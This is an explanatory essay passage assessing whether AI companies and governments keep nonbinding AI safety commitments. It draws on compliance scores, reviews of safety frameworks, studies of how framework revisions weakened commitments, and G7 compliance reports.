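Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had done what it promised. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files needed to copy a model, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 companies scoring zero.

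A zero means the researchers found no public proof, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some signatories also do little model development. The score is therefore better evidence of what companies disclosed than of what they did. It also does not show whether the commitments influenced companies, because a company may have tested its models for danger long before it promised to. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether it changed what they did.

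At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework explaining how they would do this. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 of the 20 signatories as having published a framework by late 2025. Six had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

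The compliance rate for the Seoul commitments is 60 per cent, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, which the commitments drew on. Of the 17 companies that had none, nine published one after promising to. This is decent evidence of influence, since the nine included smaller developers such as Magic, Cohere and the South Korean company Naver, which had faced less public pressure to write one, though some may also have been preparing for European legislation. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, still had no published framework in June 2026.

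Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the promise. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could do much better without devising new practices. None of the 12 committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. By comparison, governments that the anti-torture committee visits can withhold its reports but cannot rewrite them.

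Companies also revise these frameworks, as proponents of soft law would wish, but the revisions have mostly loosened them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of 306 existing commitments that had changed materially, 230 (75 per cent) had become weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, so a framework can grow longer while its older commitments weaken.

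Zhu then checked whether readers could have learned of each change from the company's own announcement. They could not for 64 per cent of changes on a strict test, and for 30 per cent on a lenient one. Companies were more open about improvements. On the strict test, their announcements failed to identify 52 per cent of improvements and 70 per cent of weakened commitments. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by a doubling of the pace of AI research, but removed that figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. The exact percentages are uncertain because Zhu relied on language models for much of the coding and no other person checked it independently. He does not claim that companies hid the changes deliberately.

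These findings qualify the case for fast revision. Governments had to negotiate each revision of the prison rules, and Denmark put its objections on record, but an AI company can weaken its own standard without asking anyone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that some observers thought Anthropic's May 2025 revision weakened its policy, and that no outside body could demand a justification.

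The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The grades it gave companies are therefore open to dispute. Mistral, which received an F, objected that they penalise companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' judgment. Stelling and colleagues also record that Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitments in 2026, though they credit the company with explaining the decision at length.

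### What governments did

A company's conduct is only indirect evidence about states. A company may keep a promise because customers expect it, even though no government has acted, or break one even though its government is drafting a law in response. Rivals, investors and lawsuits also influence companies. To learn whether a nonbinding text changed state practice, researchers have to look at what governments legislated, bought, tested or followed up.

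Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, had a chance to follow up in July 2025, when the government was asked in parliament how it had assessed Google's compliance in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that its AI Security Institute regularly held discussions with developers. Private discussions may achieve a good deal, but the anti-torture committee and GRECO also put findings in writing and ask for a reply.

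California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violations. Under the EU's AI Act, developers can show that they meet their duties by signing a code of practice that requires such a framework. Safety frameworks, which companies first wrote voluntarily, thus gained legal force within two years of the Seoul summit, much faster than courts made any prison standard binding. Legislators could have copied the idea directly from the companies, so it is unclear how much the summit contributed.

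Elsewhere, governments still rely mainly on soft law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 101 instruments and found only six regulations or similar rules made under a statute. Just 32 recommendations, 8 per cent of the provisions counted, came from bodies with enforcement powers.

The only regular scores for states' compliance with nonbinding AI commitments come from the G7 Research Group, a network based at the University of Toronto. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026), by the network's founder, puts G7 members' compliance at 74 per cent for the G7's AI and quantum commitments, and at 91 per cent for the AI, quantum and digital commitments made in 2025. Both figures are much higher than most of the companies' scores, but the states' commitments were easier to keep. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance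 Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assesses 20 commitments, including six digital ones whose scores average 91 per cent. Only two of the six are mainly about AI, one to keep investing in programmes that help small businesses adopt AI and the other to use AI in energy systems.

Governments that hope to gain from AI would probably have done both without a summit, so the scores measure compliance but are weak evidence of influence. The scale is also generous, since partial compliance earns 50 per cent. The lowest of the 20 scores, 31 per cent, was for a commitment that required the G7 to agree on common criteria for trading critical minerals, and no member fully complied with it.
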